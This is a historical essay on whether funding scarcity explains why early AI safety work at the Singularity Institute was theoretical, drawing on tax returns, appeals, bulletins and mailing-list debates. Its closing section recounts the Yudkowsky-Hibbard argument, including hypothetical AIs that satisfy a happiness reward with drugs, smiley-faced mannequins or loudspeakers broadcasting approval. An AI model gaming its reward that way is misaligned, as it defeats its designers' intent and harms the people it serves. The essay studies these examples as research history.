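# Funding scarcity and the choice of research methods in early AI safety

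## The claim, the records and what would count as evidence

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Between 2000 and about 2012 only a handful of people worked on it, and much of their writing came from two organizations. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a US nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, worked on "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Its main researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, with initial money from the donor James Martin, and it closed in 2024. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that AI safety became a major focus of the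 institute only around 2010.

Most of this early work was prose argument or mathematics. Hardly anyone ran an experiment. One obvious explanation is that nobody could afford to.

In its strongest form, the claim is that about $100,000 a year pays for people to think and write. When Yudkowsky lost his sponsors in November 2002, he set out his costs on a public mailing list in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He wrote that he had been living on $24,000 a year plus free housing from two of the institute's backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, and guessed that $32,000 would replace both. At that price, $100,000 would support three researchers.

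A budget of $100,000 would not have set up one experimental scientist at a leading university. That same year, three economists at Cornell, Ehrenberg, Rizzo and Jakubson (2003), asked department chairs what it cost to get a new scientist started, counting laboratory renovation, equipment, assistants and some salary. *Who Bears the Growing Cost of Science at Universities?* put the average for a new assistant professor at the top tier of private research universities between $390,237 and $489,000, depending on the field. The budget would have covered about a quarter of the lowest of these averages. According to the claim, people therefore did the kind of research they could pay for, and the field became theoretical.

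The comparison makes the claim look a little stronger than it is. The survey covered physics and astronomy, biology, chemistry and engineering, whereas testing a learning program takes a computer rather than laboratory equipment such as a fume hood. But Ehrenberg and colleagues also note that theorists, who a generation earlier had needed only desks, pencils and paper, now often required supercomputers, so theory is not always the cheap option either. The claim depends on the price of an experiment on AI, which a survey of other fields cannot provide.

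### Three kinds of "theoretical"

The word "theoretical" also covers several kinds of work that may have different causes. Armchair theory is research done by reasoning and writing, without collecting data or building a system. Formal work consists of stating definitions and proving theorems. Empirical work involves collecting data or running experiments, including experiments on software. The early field produced armchair prose, arguments on mailing lists, and formal papers by single authors.

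Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a monograph on how to design a benevolent AI, is a good example of the prose. His own institute published it, so he had no referees to satisfy, and he had no co-authors to wait for. Lack of money may have contributed to his writing a monograph, but he would have been just as free to write one with ten times the income.

Mailing lists cost almost nothing, so their use fits the claim. But they also suit people who live far apart and are used to arguing by email, and more money would not obviously change that habit. The medium is also weak evidence of what work people planned. In July 2001, for example, Yudkowsky used a futurist mailing list called Extropians to discuss how to build software. In *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, he argued that open-source development was wrong for general AI because the work might need "a heckuva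 lot of coding" by a very tightly knit team.

Formal work is also different, because it takes training that most people lack. One example is the 2009 paper "Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence" by Peter de Blanc, then a visiting fellow at the institute. A shortage of money could explain why one person wrote such a paper alone, but not why that person was proving theorems, since an organization that can support one mathematician could have supported one programmer instead.

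### What a tax return shows

The best financial record of the institute is the annual return that most US charities above a minimum size must file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The full return is Form 990, though small charities may file the shorter Form 990-EZ. Both are public. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the institute's returns from 2000 onward. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organization's charity database, has the documents from 2001 onward but provides extracted figures only from 2010.

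Even the short form, the IRS's *Short Form Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2005), has lines for contributions and other income, for grants, salaries, professional fees and rent, and for assets at the start and end of the year. The charity must also describe its accomplishments and list its officers and directors with their pay and average weekly hours. The long form also divides spending among programs, management and fundraising.

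For the early 2000s, the form a charity filed is itself evidence of its income. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000), a charity could use the short form, 990-EZ, only if its gross receipts for the year were under $100,000 and its total assets at year's end were under $250,000. Gross receipts are counted before subtracting any costs, so they are never smaller than revenue. A short form therefore indicates that the charity's revenue that year was under $100,000. A long form proves much less, because a charity under both limits could still choose to file it.

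The limits then moved. According to the IRS's *Forms 990, Moving From the Old to the New* (2008), the tax authority redesigned the long form for 2008 and, to give smaller charities time to adjust, raised the short-form limits tenfold for that year. It lowered them in two steps, to $200,000 in receipts and $500,000 in assets from 2010. Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor who went through the institute's returns, recorded in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) which form it had filed each year. Put together, the two give this:

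| Tax year | Short form allowed below (receipts / assets) | Institute filed | What the form alone implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | $100,000 / $250,000 | Short | Income under $100,000 each year |
| 2005–2007 | $100,000 / $250,000 | Long | Nothing certain |
| 2008 | $1,000,000 / $2,500,000 | Short | Income under $1 million |
| 2009 | $500,000 / $1,250,000 | Long | Nothing certain |

For the 2008 row, the form shows only that the institute's income was below $1 million. A reader who applied the old limit would misread it as showing that income had dropped back below $100,000.

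The figures also need careful reading. Reinhart noticed that the 2006 return opened with a balance $70,179 lower than the previous year's accounts implied. Yudkowsky's pay for 2009 appears higher than it was because the payroll company included his pay for January 2010. From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants rather than a salary, so a reader who checks only the salary line will miss what its main researcher was paid.

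Some resources never appear on the tax return. The IRS told charities to leave donated services, and the free use of equipment or buildings, out of their contributions. The Atkinses' free housing was such a gift, and by Yudkowsky's estimate it made up about a quarter of his fellowship's value. The form also had no line for the number of volunteers until its 2008 redesign, and then only on the long version. Carl Shulman wrote several papers for the institute as a volunteer before it hired him, as its new executive director Luke Muehlhauser mentioned in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. The institute's program for visiting fellows covered room, board and airfare "but no other stipend", as Anna Salamon explained in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. The accounts would show spending on these fellows as rent and groceries, rather than as the wages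 a university would report.

So the institute had more resources than its returns show. This weakens the claim less than extra money would have, because the additional resources were spare bedrooms and people's time, which are hard to convert into equipment.

The largest gap in the tax returns is how the researchers spent their time. The returns list officers' weekly hours and include a paragraph on accomplishments, but they don't show whether someone spent a given month on proofs or on email. Reinhart wanted to donate after reading the returns, but he still asked the institute to say more about what its research fellows were working on. "Tax documents can only tell us so much," he wrote. Evidence about methods has to come from the papers, the list archives and the interviews.

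### Five other explanations

One of those interviews is especially useful because it touches on several explanations at once. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities for donors, questioned Jasen Murray and others at the institute, and Karnofsky's notes (2011) record their answers. The main rivals to the money explanation are these:

1. Theory had to come before building, so that the institute's work on decision theory and on stable goals was, as its staff put it to Karnofsky, groundwork for a later attempt at Friendly AI.
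2. Secrecy mattered, because general knowledge of how to build powerful AI could help somebody build a dangerous one first.
3. There was nothing suitable to study, since the AI programs of the time did not behave in the ways that worried people.
4. The people involved had the skills of writers, philosophers and mathematicians, and Yudkowsky himself, replying in the online discussion *How do I know that supporting SI...* to a skeptic who feared that donations would only pay for recruiting more supporters, rested his case on being able to find "good math problems to solve".
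5. Donors had tastes, and the institute did the kinds of work that its donors liked to pay for.

These are not independent of money or of each other. Skills are the clearest example. A commenter in another online discussion, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, was confident that "abundant funding" would let the institute assemble a team of pretty competent researchers. If that was right, the apparent shortage of skill was partly due to a lack of money for salaries.

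Economists who study poor countries have a similar problem, because such countries are short of nearly everything. In growth diagnostics, they look for the "most binding constraint", which Santos and Hani explain in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* is the obstacle whose removal would do most for growth. It can be identified only by comparing it with the other obstacles. For research methods, the binding constraint is the shortage whose relief would have changed the methods people used. The institute was short of money, but if extra money would only have bought more essays, then money limited how much it produced and something else determined the method.

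Drawing on more than a decade of practice, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* that a shortage of finance is especially hard to disprove. The same would hold in early AI safety, because almost any project that did not happen might have happened with enough money. The claim therefore needs tests that it could fail.

### Four tests

The most direct test is what people said at the time. If lack of money was keeping them from experiments, they should have mentioned machines, or engineers to run them, in their appeals for funds. Yudkowsky mentioned neither in his 2002 appeal. He wanted enough to live on, and expected to give up going to conferences if he had only $24,000. That proves little by itself, since the appeal was only for his own fellowship. Anyone raising money also has a reason to say that money is the obstacle.

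Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Karnofsky's recommendation could have brought the institute donors, but when he asked whether substantially more funding would lead to substantially more activity, its staff said that they had no "immediate plans for more funding". They added that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork and the right team existed. Their answer is evidence against money being the binding constraint in 2011, but much weaker evidence about 2002, when the institute was far poorer.

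Another test is whether methods changed when income did. If the claim is right, experiments should appear fairly soon after the money does. If the institute grew richer and hired more theorists, beliefs or skills look like the better explanation. A turn toward experiments after new money would be weaker evidence for the claim than no change would be against it, because AI systems were improving over the same years and could also have caused the turn.

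The methods of richer contemporaries who worried about the same dangers are also evidence. The claim would be stronger if people with university posts or company budgets tested these dangers on real software, and weaker if they too wrote essays and proved theorems. The Future of Humanity Institute is a weaker comparison than its place at Oxford suggests, since Sandberg describes its early years as "funding-constrained". Any richer group will also differ in ways other than money, most obviously in its members' training.

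The last test is the cost of the experiment itself. For a study that was possible with the software and hardware of a given year, this includes the machine, the computing time and the salary of a person able to do it. If the total is within $100,000, lack of money did not rule the study out, although the institute would still have had to give up something else to pay for it. An experiment that looks cheap and obvious now may still have depended on an idea that nobody had in 2003, which the cost would not show. Other experiments may have been impossible because the kind of system they required did not exist yet, and a larger budget would not have helped unless it was large enough to build the system too.

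## 2000 to 2005: the Singularity Institute's money and plans

The founders of the Singularity Institute meant to write software. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described how a small group could bring about the "Singularity", the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The group would build a seed AI, a program that improves its own code until it exceeds human ability. Yudkowsky wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He feared that a war fought with nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules, could wipe out humanity if a superhuman mind did not arrive first.

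The institute planned to begin with a new programming language, Flare, and a core AI design called Aicore, which it would give away as open-source software. It expected companies to use the AI for routine, profitable work, such as helping programmers find bugs, and an industry to grow around it as one had around Linux. That industry would supply improvements and computing power. Finally, a team paid by the institute would build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

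Lack of money shaped this plan from the start. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project "with a realistic level of funding", and he chose open source partly so that outsiders would do much of the testing and debugging. He estimated that about $100,000 would start the project and $300,000 would fund it for three years, with one programmer working on Flare and Yudkowsky himself on Aicore. With $30,000, he would launch anyway and hope to attract donors. With no money, he would still have at least three part-time volunteers and "should still be able to start development", though slowly.

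Even in the zero-dollar version of the plan, Yudkowsky intended to write code, which is some evidence against the idea that poverty made the field theoretical. He disliked the prospect of working without money, and argued at length that "shoestring" operations burn people out and leave no slack when something goes wrong. But he did not propose theory as a cheap alternative. He believed his existing ideas were enough to build on, and he called implementing Aicore his primary task.

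One part of the plan does support the money explanation. Yudkowsky wanted more research in cognitive science, but extra money would go first to hiring more programmers. The institute would fund cognitive science, along with publicity and a study of survival shelters in space, only if it had still more money. He would fund the least urgent research only with money that could not go to anything better, such as a grant from a foundation with its own interests. A richer institute that followed this plan would probably have funded some empirical work eventually, but only after hiring many programmers, and the work would have been on cognition in general.

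### The founding, and Flare

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses incorporated the institute on July 27, 2000, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On its tax returns up to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute, now called MIRI, wants AI development to stop, but it describes its original goal as accelerating progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

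Within weeks, on September 1, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete and explained why in a note at the top. He wrote that he now understood seed AI better, and that a private team might be able to build one with fewer resources than he had supposed. The open-source effort and the new industry, the most elaborate part of the software plan, might therefore be unnecessary. He kept them only as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

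In April 2001 the institute received tax-exempt status, so donors could deduct their gifts. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky described its current work as analyzing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and its "long-term purpose" as building a seed AI. His monograph *Creating Friendly AI* came out that June, and on July 23 the institute formally began developing Flare under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. The institute was therefore producing theory and starting on software while the Atkinses were still funding it.

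Timelines records that the institute officially canceled Flare, a programming language meant for AI, in 2003, without giving a reason. The institute had lost its main sponsors in November 2002, and at about the same time Yudkowsky decided that he did not know how to build an AI safely. Either could have led to the cancellation. The software work stopped while the theoretical work continued, as one would expect if money decided the method, but also if Yudkowsky had simply changed his mind.

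### What the institute had to spend

Yearly totals for this period are hard to recover. Reinhart had no data for 2000 or 2001, but gave some year-end balances for later years and found that income exceeded spending in all of those years except 2008. Together with the short-form limits, this information puts bounds on the yearly totals.

| Year | Form | Income | Spending and balance |
|---|---|---|---|
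| 2000 | Short | Under $100,000 | No figure |
| 2001 | Not in Reinhart's study | No figure; gifts deductible from April | No figure |
| 2002 | Short | Under $100,000 | Less than income; included a research grant to Yudkowsky |
| 2003 | Short | Under $100,000 | Less than income; included a research grant to Yudkowsky |
| 2004 | Short | Under $100,000 | Less than income; about $32,450 left at year's end |
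| 2005 | Long | At least about $133,000 | At least about $70,000; about $95,100 left at year's end |

The figures in the 2005 row have to be calculated from the institute's returns. The institute began the year with about $32,450, and its 2005 return implied that it finished with $165,284, a gain of roughly $133,000. The next return opened with only $95,105, about $70,000 less. Reinhart, who noticed this gap, attributed it to the institute listing about $72,000 of program costs in one part of the 2005 form and failing to subtract most of them in another. If so, income in 2005 was at least $133,000 plus whatever costs the institute did subtract, and spending was at least $70,000. Both could have been a good deal higher. The 2004 return also has an addition error of less than five dollars.

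From 2002 through 2004, the institute took in less altogether than the $300,000 Yudkowsky had wanted for two programmers over three years, so it never had the budget he had called solid. Its budget was closer to his $30,000 version, with one full-time person and the hope of attracting donors.

The institute also did not spend everything it received. The $32,450 it held at the end of 2004 would have supported a second researcher on subsistence pay for a year, at the rate Yudkowsky had quoted in 2002. The unspent money is only weak evidence that the institute had no better use for it, since any charity that depends on irregular gifts needs some savings.

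The institute was also short of money partly because it lacked people to raise it. Yudkowsky had originally wanted somebody else to act as founder, calling foundations and meeting donors, because he did not think he had the personality for it. The institute had no executive director until it appointed Tyler Emerson in March 2004. The following year, its income passed $100,000. Peter Thiel's offer to match donations may have helped a little, but it opened only on December 20, 2005.

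### The appeal of November 2002

Brian Atkins announced the loss of funding in a message that Yudkowsky quoted at the top of his appeal. He blamed a long series of personal financial troubles and wrote that he and Sabine still believed in the institute and would stay on its board. The loss affected only Yudkowsky's fellowship, and Atkins stressed that the institute's main fund was intact and still growing.

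The fellowship was separate because Yudkowsky was both a director of the institute and its paid researcher. To avoid any appearance of a director paying himself out of public donations, the institute would fund his fellowship only from gifts that donors had specifically released for it. The law didn't require this rule, which Yudkowsky called a "voluntary, self-imposed policy", and Reinhart found it noted on the returns. The institute therefore had money in November 2002 that it would not spend on its own researcher. It must have had less than $32,450 at the end of that year, because that was its balance after surpluses in 2003 and 2004. Without the rule, the institute could have funded Yudkowsky for another year at most.

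He had savings, and an earlier major donor had given enough for four more months from November. If no new sponsor appeared, he would live on his savings until they ran low, then look for a job that left him some mental energy for the work. He wrote that he would count this as a failure, because the work could not "realistically be done on a part-time basis".

Theory also needed funding, which complicates the usual picture of it as what people do when the money runs out. Under the 2000 plan, part-time volunteers could at least make a slow start on the code. By 2002 Yudkowsky was mostly building a movement and developing Friendly AI theory, and he thought this work needed somebody full-time. That would cost only about $32,000 a year, but the institute could not count on having the money.

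Yudkowsky was also pessimistic about foundations. Three years earlier he had thought that their grants might be the best source of early funding. Now he gave three reasons to expect little from most of the big ones:

- Their areas of interest were too narrow for a "maverick, category-defying" project.
- Their funding cycles were so long that no money would arrive for many months.
- Committees ran them, and the members were afraid of looking foolish in front of each other.

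He named only one good prospect, the Ashoka Foundation, which backs individual social entrepreneurs, and he had already asked somebody to consider nominating him. Otherwise he hoped for money from small foundations whose founders could decide quickly without answering to anyone, or from individuals, whom he considered the most likely source.

He gave no example of an application that a foundation had turned down, so these reasons are a fundraiser's guess about why some sources of funding were unavailable. But his guess about individuals was right. The largest donor in the spring of 2004 was Edwin Evans, who gave $7,000. MIRI now lists Evans among contributors who have given at least $500,000 each, and ProPublica lists him as chair of MIRI's board in later years.

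The type of donor may have mattered as well as the amount donated. A foundation would have wanted a proposal for a defined piece of research, probably in a field its committee recognized. An individual could give Yudkowsky money and let him decide how to use it. If Yudkowsky was right about foundations, an institute willing to fit its methods to its funding had a reason to propose something more conventional, such as the cognitive science he had mentioned in 2000, but the Singularity Institute stayed with work that only sympathetic individuals would pay for.

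### Why Yudkowsky stopped planning to write code

Yudkowsky also changed his mind in the same season, and that change competes with money as an explanation. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts how, in late 2002, he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realized that they would have killed everybody, himself included, if anyone had managed to build them. He had already accepted that an AI needed to be Friendly, but had still assumed that things would work out. Now he decided that he had to stop and admit, "I'm not ready to write code."

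According to Yudkowsky, people in the field wanted to see programs or, failing that, a team of programmers. Someone with neither could still earn a little credit by claiming to be ready and short only of funds. But anyone who admitted to not yet knowing how to do it lost status at once, and Yudkowsky wrote that this was partly why he had put off saying so.

The essay is a recollection, published six years later by a man whose reputation rested partly on the story it tells. His requests at the time provide some check on it. According to Timelines' summary of his April 2003 update to supporters, he wrote that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. He was still trying to assemble a programming team, but he now saw the shortage as one of people with unusual ability.

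Yudkowsky tried to solve this shortage with a book about clear thinking, which would have been an odd choice if pay had been the main difficulty. He seems to have been looking for people who would come because they were convinced. Better pay might also have helped. Reinhart thought in 2011 that first-rate programmers would be expensive to recruit and that more money in the bank would help the institute hire them.

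### The bulletin of May 2004

Eighteen months after the appeal, the institute still depended on each new donation to keep going. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, announced a "Challenge Grant Challenge". Once major donors had pledged a total of $10,000, the institute would have 90 days to raise another $10,000 for them to match. The first pledge was for $2,000. All the money would go toward "a subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. At the rate he had quoted in 2002, the full $20,000 would have covered him for seven and a half months.

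Emerson also printed the names and gifts of everyone who had donated in March and April. The gifts total $9,160 if each monthly pledge is counted once for each month, and Evans's $7,000 was more than three-quarters of that. Five people had pledged a total of $280 a month, which over a year would have paid for less than six weeks of Yudkowsky's time.

In an update on the institute's AI work in the same bulletin, Emerson wrote that its main project was still to develop software that would be the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of things that people can. The theoretical framework for the AI was "close to completion", but the theory of how to make it Friendly was much less advanced. The institute would not begin the project until that theory was ready. Its policy was not to start any project with "a major potential for existential risk", meaning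 a risk to the survival of humanity, until it had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity.

This rule was demanding because it required a proof, and the institute so far had only an informal treatment in *Creating Friendly AI* and what Emerson called "strong progress" toward a formal theory. He still described the institute as close enough to begin forming the development team. The team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and the institute was looking for others with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. Volunteers who were good enough might be able to start immediately. Emerson did not explain what programmers would do before the formal theory existed.

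To explain why the institute worked on AI, Emerson reprinted several reasons from its list of frequently asked questions, most of which compared AI with brain-computer interfaces and similar technology. The institute wrote that AI would probably arrive first, that a small or medium-sized organization could do more to advance it, that partial success along the way would be more useful, and that a serious project would take "fewer resources to initiate". It planned to branch out once it had enough money for several projects, and to concentrate on one until then.

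A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a message Yudkowsky wrote on December 9, 2002, a month after losing the Atkinses' support. In it, Yudkowsky said he would have liked to see research organizations working on human intelligence enhancement. He would have offered his ideas to anyone willing to put up at least $100 million a year, provided there was also some way around the legal problems with the US drug regulator. He gave these obstacles as the reason for his institute's focus on AI: "Hence the Singularity Institute 'for Artificial Intelligence'."

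In this case scarcity did affect what kind of research the institute took up. Devices that connect to the brain, or treatments that improve it, need laboratories, surgeons and clinical trials, and Yudkowsky gave their cost as a reason for not pursuing them. His figure was more than a thousand times the institute's annual income at the time, so no gift it could realistically have hoped for would have changed the decision. But this was a choice of field, and it led the institute to computers, where the cheapest plan of 2000 had been for one programmer to build something and test it on an ordinary machine.

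The shortage of money just as clearly limited the number of staff. The institute was struggling to pay one person a subsistence wage, so it could not hire the couple of dozen employees Yudkowsky had once imagined. Emerson described doing theory before software as a safety policy and did not attribute it to money.

### Whether the policy was a rationalization

In late 2002 the Singularity Institute lost the money it would have needed to build anything, and by 2004 it had a principle against building anything yet. Under that principle, the remaining work was for one person to think, which was about all the institute could afford. The lack of money could have led to the principle without anyone lying, because people often come to believe in the value of what they are able to do.

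The dates do not rule out the cynical account. In his letter of November 7, 2002, Yudkowsky mentions the aim of developing as much Friendly AI theory "as possible in advance", and describes this work as having already made substantial progress. So he was doing theory ahead of building while the Atkinses still supported him. But doing as much as possible in advance is a much looser rule than building nothing until there is a proof, and the strict rule appears in the bulletin, after the money had gone. Letters or board minutes from the summer of 2002 that stated the strict rule would be strong evidence against the cynical account. A message from 2003 complaining that Flare had ended because there was no money to pay a programmer would be strong evidence for it.

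Other evidence suggests that Yudkowsky was sincere. The budget from 2000 shows that he had already decided to write code with volunteers if there was no money, and had explicitly kept that plan as a fallback. If lack of money had been the only problem after 2002, he could have used the plan, so something else must have changed between 2000 and 2004. His own account, that he came to see his designs as lethal, would explain this.

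The policy was also a worse excuse than saying that the institute could not afford programmers. By Yudkowsky's account, that would have sounded better to other AI researchers than admitting ignorance, and it might have worked better on donors too. But Emerson was still promising in 2004 that the theory was well advanced and the team was forming, so donors could still believe that the software was on its way. The policy therefore looks less harmful to the institute than Yudkowsky's essay suggests.

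Elsewhere in the same bulletin, Emerson was open about the shortage of money. He asked for a subsistence salary and admitted that the institute would take on more projects if it could pay for them. Since he had attributed one choice partly to a lack of resources, he had little reason to hide it if another choice had the same cause.

Yudkowsky also urged caution on people who had money. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he mentions arguing about Friendly AI with others who wanted to build AGI, and he criticizes researchers who had raised venture capital for fearing their competitors more than their own mistakes. He evidently thought the rule applied regardless of funding. A suspicious reader could reply that a project that cannot keep up with its rivals benefits from urging them to slow down.

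This evidence makes it more likely that Yudkowsky believed in the policy and that a lack of money made it easy to keep. The later years are a better test, because they show whether the institute kept the policy once it had more money.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the policy in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would "probably miss some important things", and that somebody else would meanwhile build a powerful AI first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome faster, which answers Legg's worry about speed but not his worry about missing things. If he was right about missing things, then designing and building AI were partly a way to find out what the theory had to cover, and an institute too poor to employ programmers was doing worse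 theory as a result.

The policy applied only to projects that could endanger humanity. A small experiment on an ordinary learning program in 2004 would have endangered nobody, so the institute was free to run one. Emerson proposed no such experiment in the bulletin, though he had volunteers, including one who had made progress every week for eight weeks. Apart from the search for seed AI programmers, his most urgent request was for help with a website about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot* that July. He wanted graphic designers, writers, and people who could raise the site's search engine ranking.

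## 1996 to 2009: research by mailing list, self-published monograph and blog

The Singularity Institute adopted its way of working from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who were arguing by email years before the institute existed. In July 1996, just after their mailing list moved to a new server, Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, posted *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) for newer subscribers who might never have read them.

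Some of the subscribers were professionals. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a guide to the archive, lists Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Yudkowsky among the notable members. The archive it describes, which includes later years, holds about 256,000 messages. A reporter for the Ottawa Citizen (1995) called Hanson "chief among the thinkers" and quoted More's rule that he would publish only what seemed to him "within the bounds of scientific possibility", a test anyone could apply without running an experiment.

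By 1999 some members had tired of the talk. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence as fast as possible. The complaints that led to it were that there was too little discussion of what to do now, that there were too many poor posts, and that "none of the people talking had the resources to actually do anything". He thought the movement was "oversupplied with brains relative to money", so he would relax the entry standards for any millionaire who might be interested.

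Members were complaining of poverty before the institute existed, which is some of the best early evidence that scarce funding shaped the choice of research methods. But they mostly wanted resources for companies and software projects. The charter's sample requests include free web space, help with programming an online poll, and somewhere to get an fMRI scan, which measures brain activity. A poll or a scan would have produced data, but Yudkowsky offered them only as examples of what a member might ask for.

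The charter also had rules for arguing, which Yudkowsky modeled on a journal that prints responses to its articles. A member could post an article, somebody could respond, and the author could answer once. Anyone who wanted to go on had to write a counter-article of equal quality and wait at least a week. A special tag marked posts that pointed out an error of reasoning. He encouraged bystanders to say who was right, so that the winner could stop arguing without seeming to concede.

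His later list, SL4, became the usual place for arguments about Friendly AI. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderators who preferred advanced topics to the basics. A critic would copy a message, split it into passages and write an objection under each, and the author would answer the objections in the same way.

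Informal exchanges took the place of peer review. Yudkowsky circulated several drafts of *Creating Friendly AI* before version 1.0, asked academics and futurists for comments, and based its 14-page list of questions and answers on what people had asked on mailing lists over the years. It opened with endorsements from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher at Webmind, and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Yudkowsky had claimed "no authority" for *The Plan to Singularity* and only thought that publishing it was better than not publishing it.

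### An argument that lasted nine years

Bill Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he became an emeritus senior scientist, according to the introduction to *muehlhauser hibbard dialogue on agi*, by Muehlhauser and Hibbard. In 2001 he published a proposal for safe AI in a computer graphics journal. He proposed that simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic motive.

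On May 9, 2003, Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, sent two mailing lists a critique of the institute's work, centered on *Creating Friendly AI*. He had four objections:

1. Yudkowsky had ignored politics. The most powerful AIs would belong to companies and governments, which would give them self-serving values unless a public movement forced through regulation.
2. The design guidelines left crucial words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined.
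3. Only an AI that was already superintelligent could work out what the monograph meant by Friendliness, and until then its programmers could teach it whatever they liked.
4. Yudkowsky treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, when it also required reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

Yudkowsky replied less than five and a half hours later. He conceded the point about undefined words, writing that the monograph was "confessedly incomplete" and that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory input and computations it knew how to perform. He conceded nothing on politics and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, including that AI would improve gradually and that officials could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it.

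Goertzel thought the key division in the discussion was between people who expected a "hard takeoff", in which one AI improves itself very quickly after a breakthrough in design, and people who expected gradual progress. Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation, which he said no one had yet managed to do. On May 29 Hibbard drafted one that would require any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, to start with human happiness as its only reward. A program trained by experts in human behavior would recognize that happiness.

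The same day, Yudkowsky objected that "euphoride", evidently a drug that makes people happy, would satisfy this rule, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. He argued that the AI would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness meant family, food, freedom and worthwhile work. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

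In 2004 Hibbard revised the proposal in a conference paper. The program that recognized happiness would now keep learning from whether people agreed with it, rather than staying fixed. His reason was that the world would change, especially under the influence of intelligent machines, and he did not mention mannequins.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard returned to Hibbard's 2001 proposal in June 2006, when Yudkowsky posted drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic book that Bostrom was co-editing, and asked readers to report any gross mistakes. One chapter used the proposal as an example of how to destroy the world, with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" replacing the earlier mannequins. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would not make a mistake that any human could avoid, and that the chapter attacked an idea he had since replaced.

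In his reply, Yudkowsky explained why he had singled out Hibbard. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, but most people who held the view had expressed it in conversation or on mailing lists, and he thought it unfair to hold "emails composed in thirty minutes" to the standard of a journal paper. So he had searched Hibbard's journal articles for a quotation. Much of the field's reasoning was in a form its own members felt they could not cite. Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal and asked list members to judge whether he was being fair.

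Yudkowsky's technical argument was better than his smiley-face example made it seem. He imagined training an AI on fifteen pictures, with three human smiles labeled good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labeled bad. The rule "human smile" fits all fifteen, but so does "anything shaped like a smile". The two rules give different answers only when the AI sees a smiley face, and nothing in that picture indicates which answer the programmers wanted. A more intelligent AI would be better at telling a smiley face from a person, but that would not make it classify them as its programmers intended.

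Hibbard answered that the AI could be rewarded for agreeing with people. He reasoned that humans agree almost unanimously about what a human is, so the AI would learn to agree too. Yudkowsky had already replied that the AI might then count tiny loudspeakers broadcasting approval as agreement. He was right that the examples alone cannot determine which rule an AI learns. But argument could not establish how often a learning program picks up the wrong rule, or whether more varied examples prevent it. Neither man suggested in these exchanges that someone train a small program to find out.

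Yudkowsky and Hibbard discussed only one experiment. Yudkowsky's chapter told a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks, but that learned instead to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In the published version he added that the story might be apocryphal, because he could not find a first-hand report. Hibbard had objected to the comparison with such a network, but neither man's argument depended on whether the network had existed.

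By the end of the 2006 exchange, Hibbard had abandoned fixed recognition of happiness but still defended reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard result in probability. On his web page *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about "dramatic effect" than truth. Yudkowsky returned to the case in a 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*.

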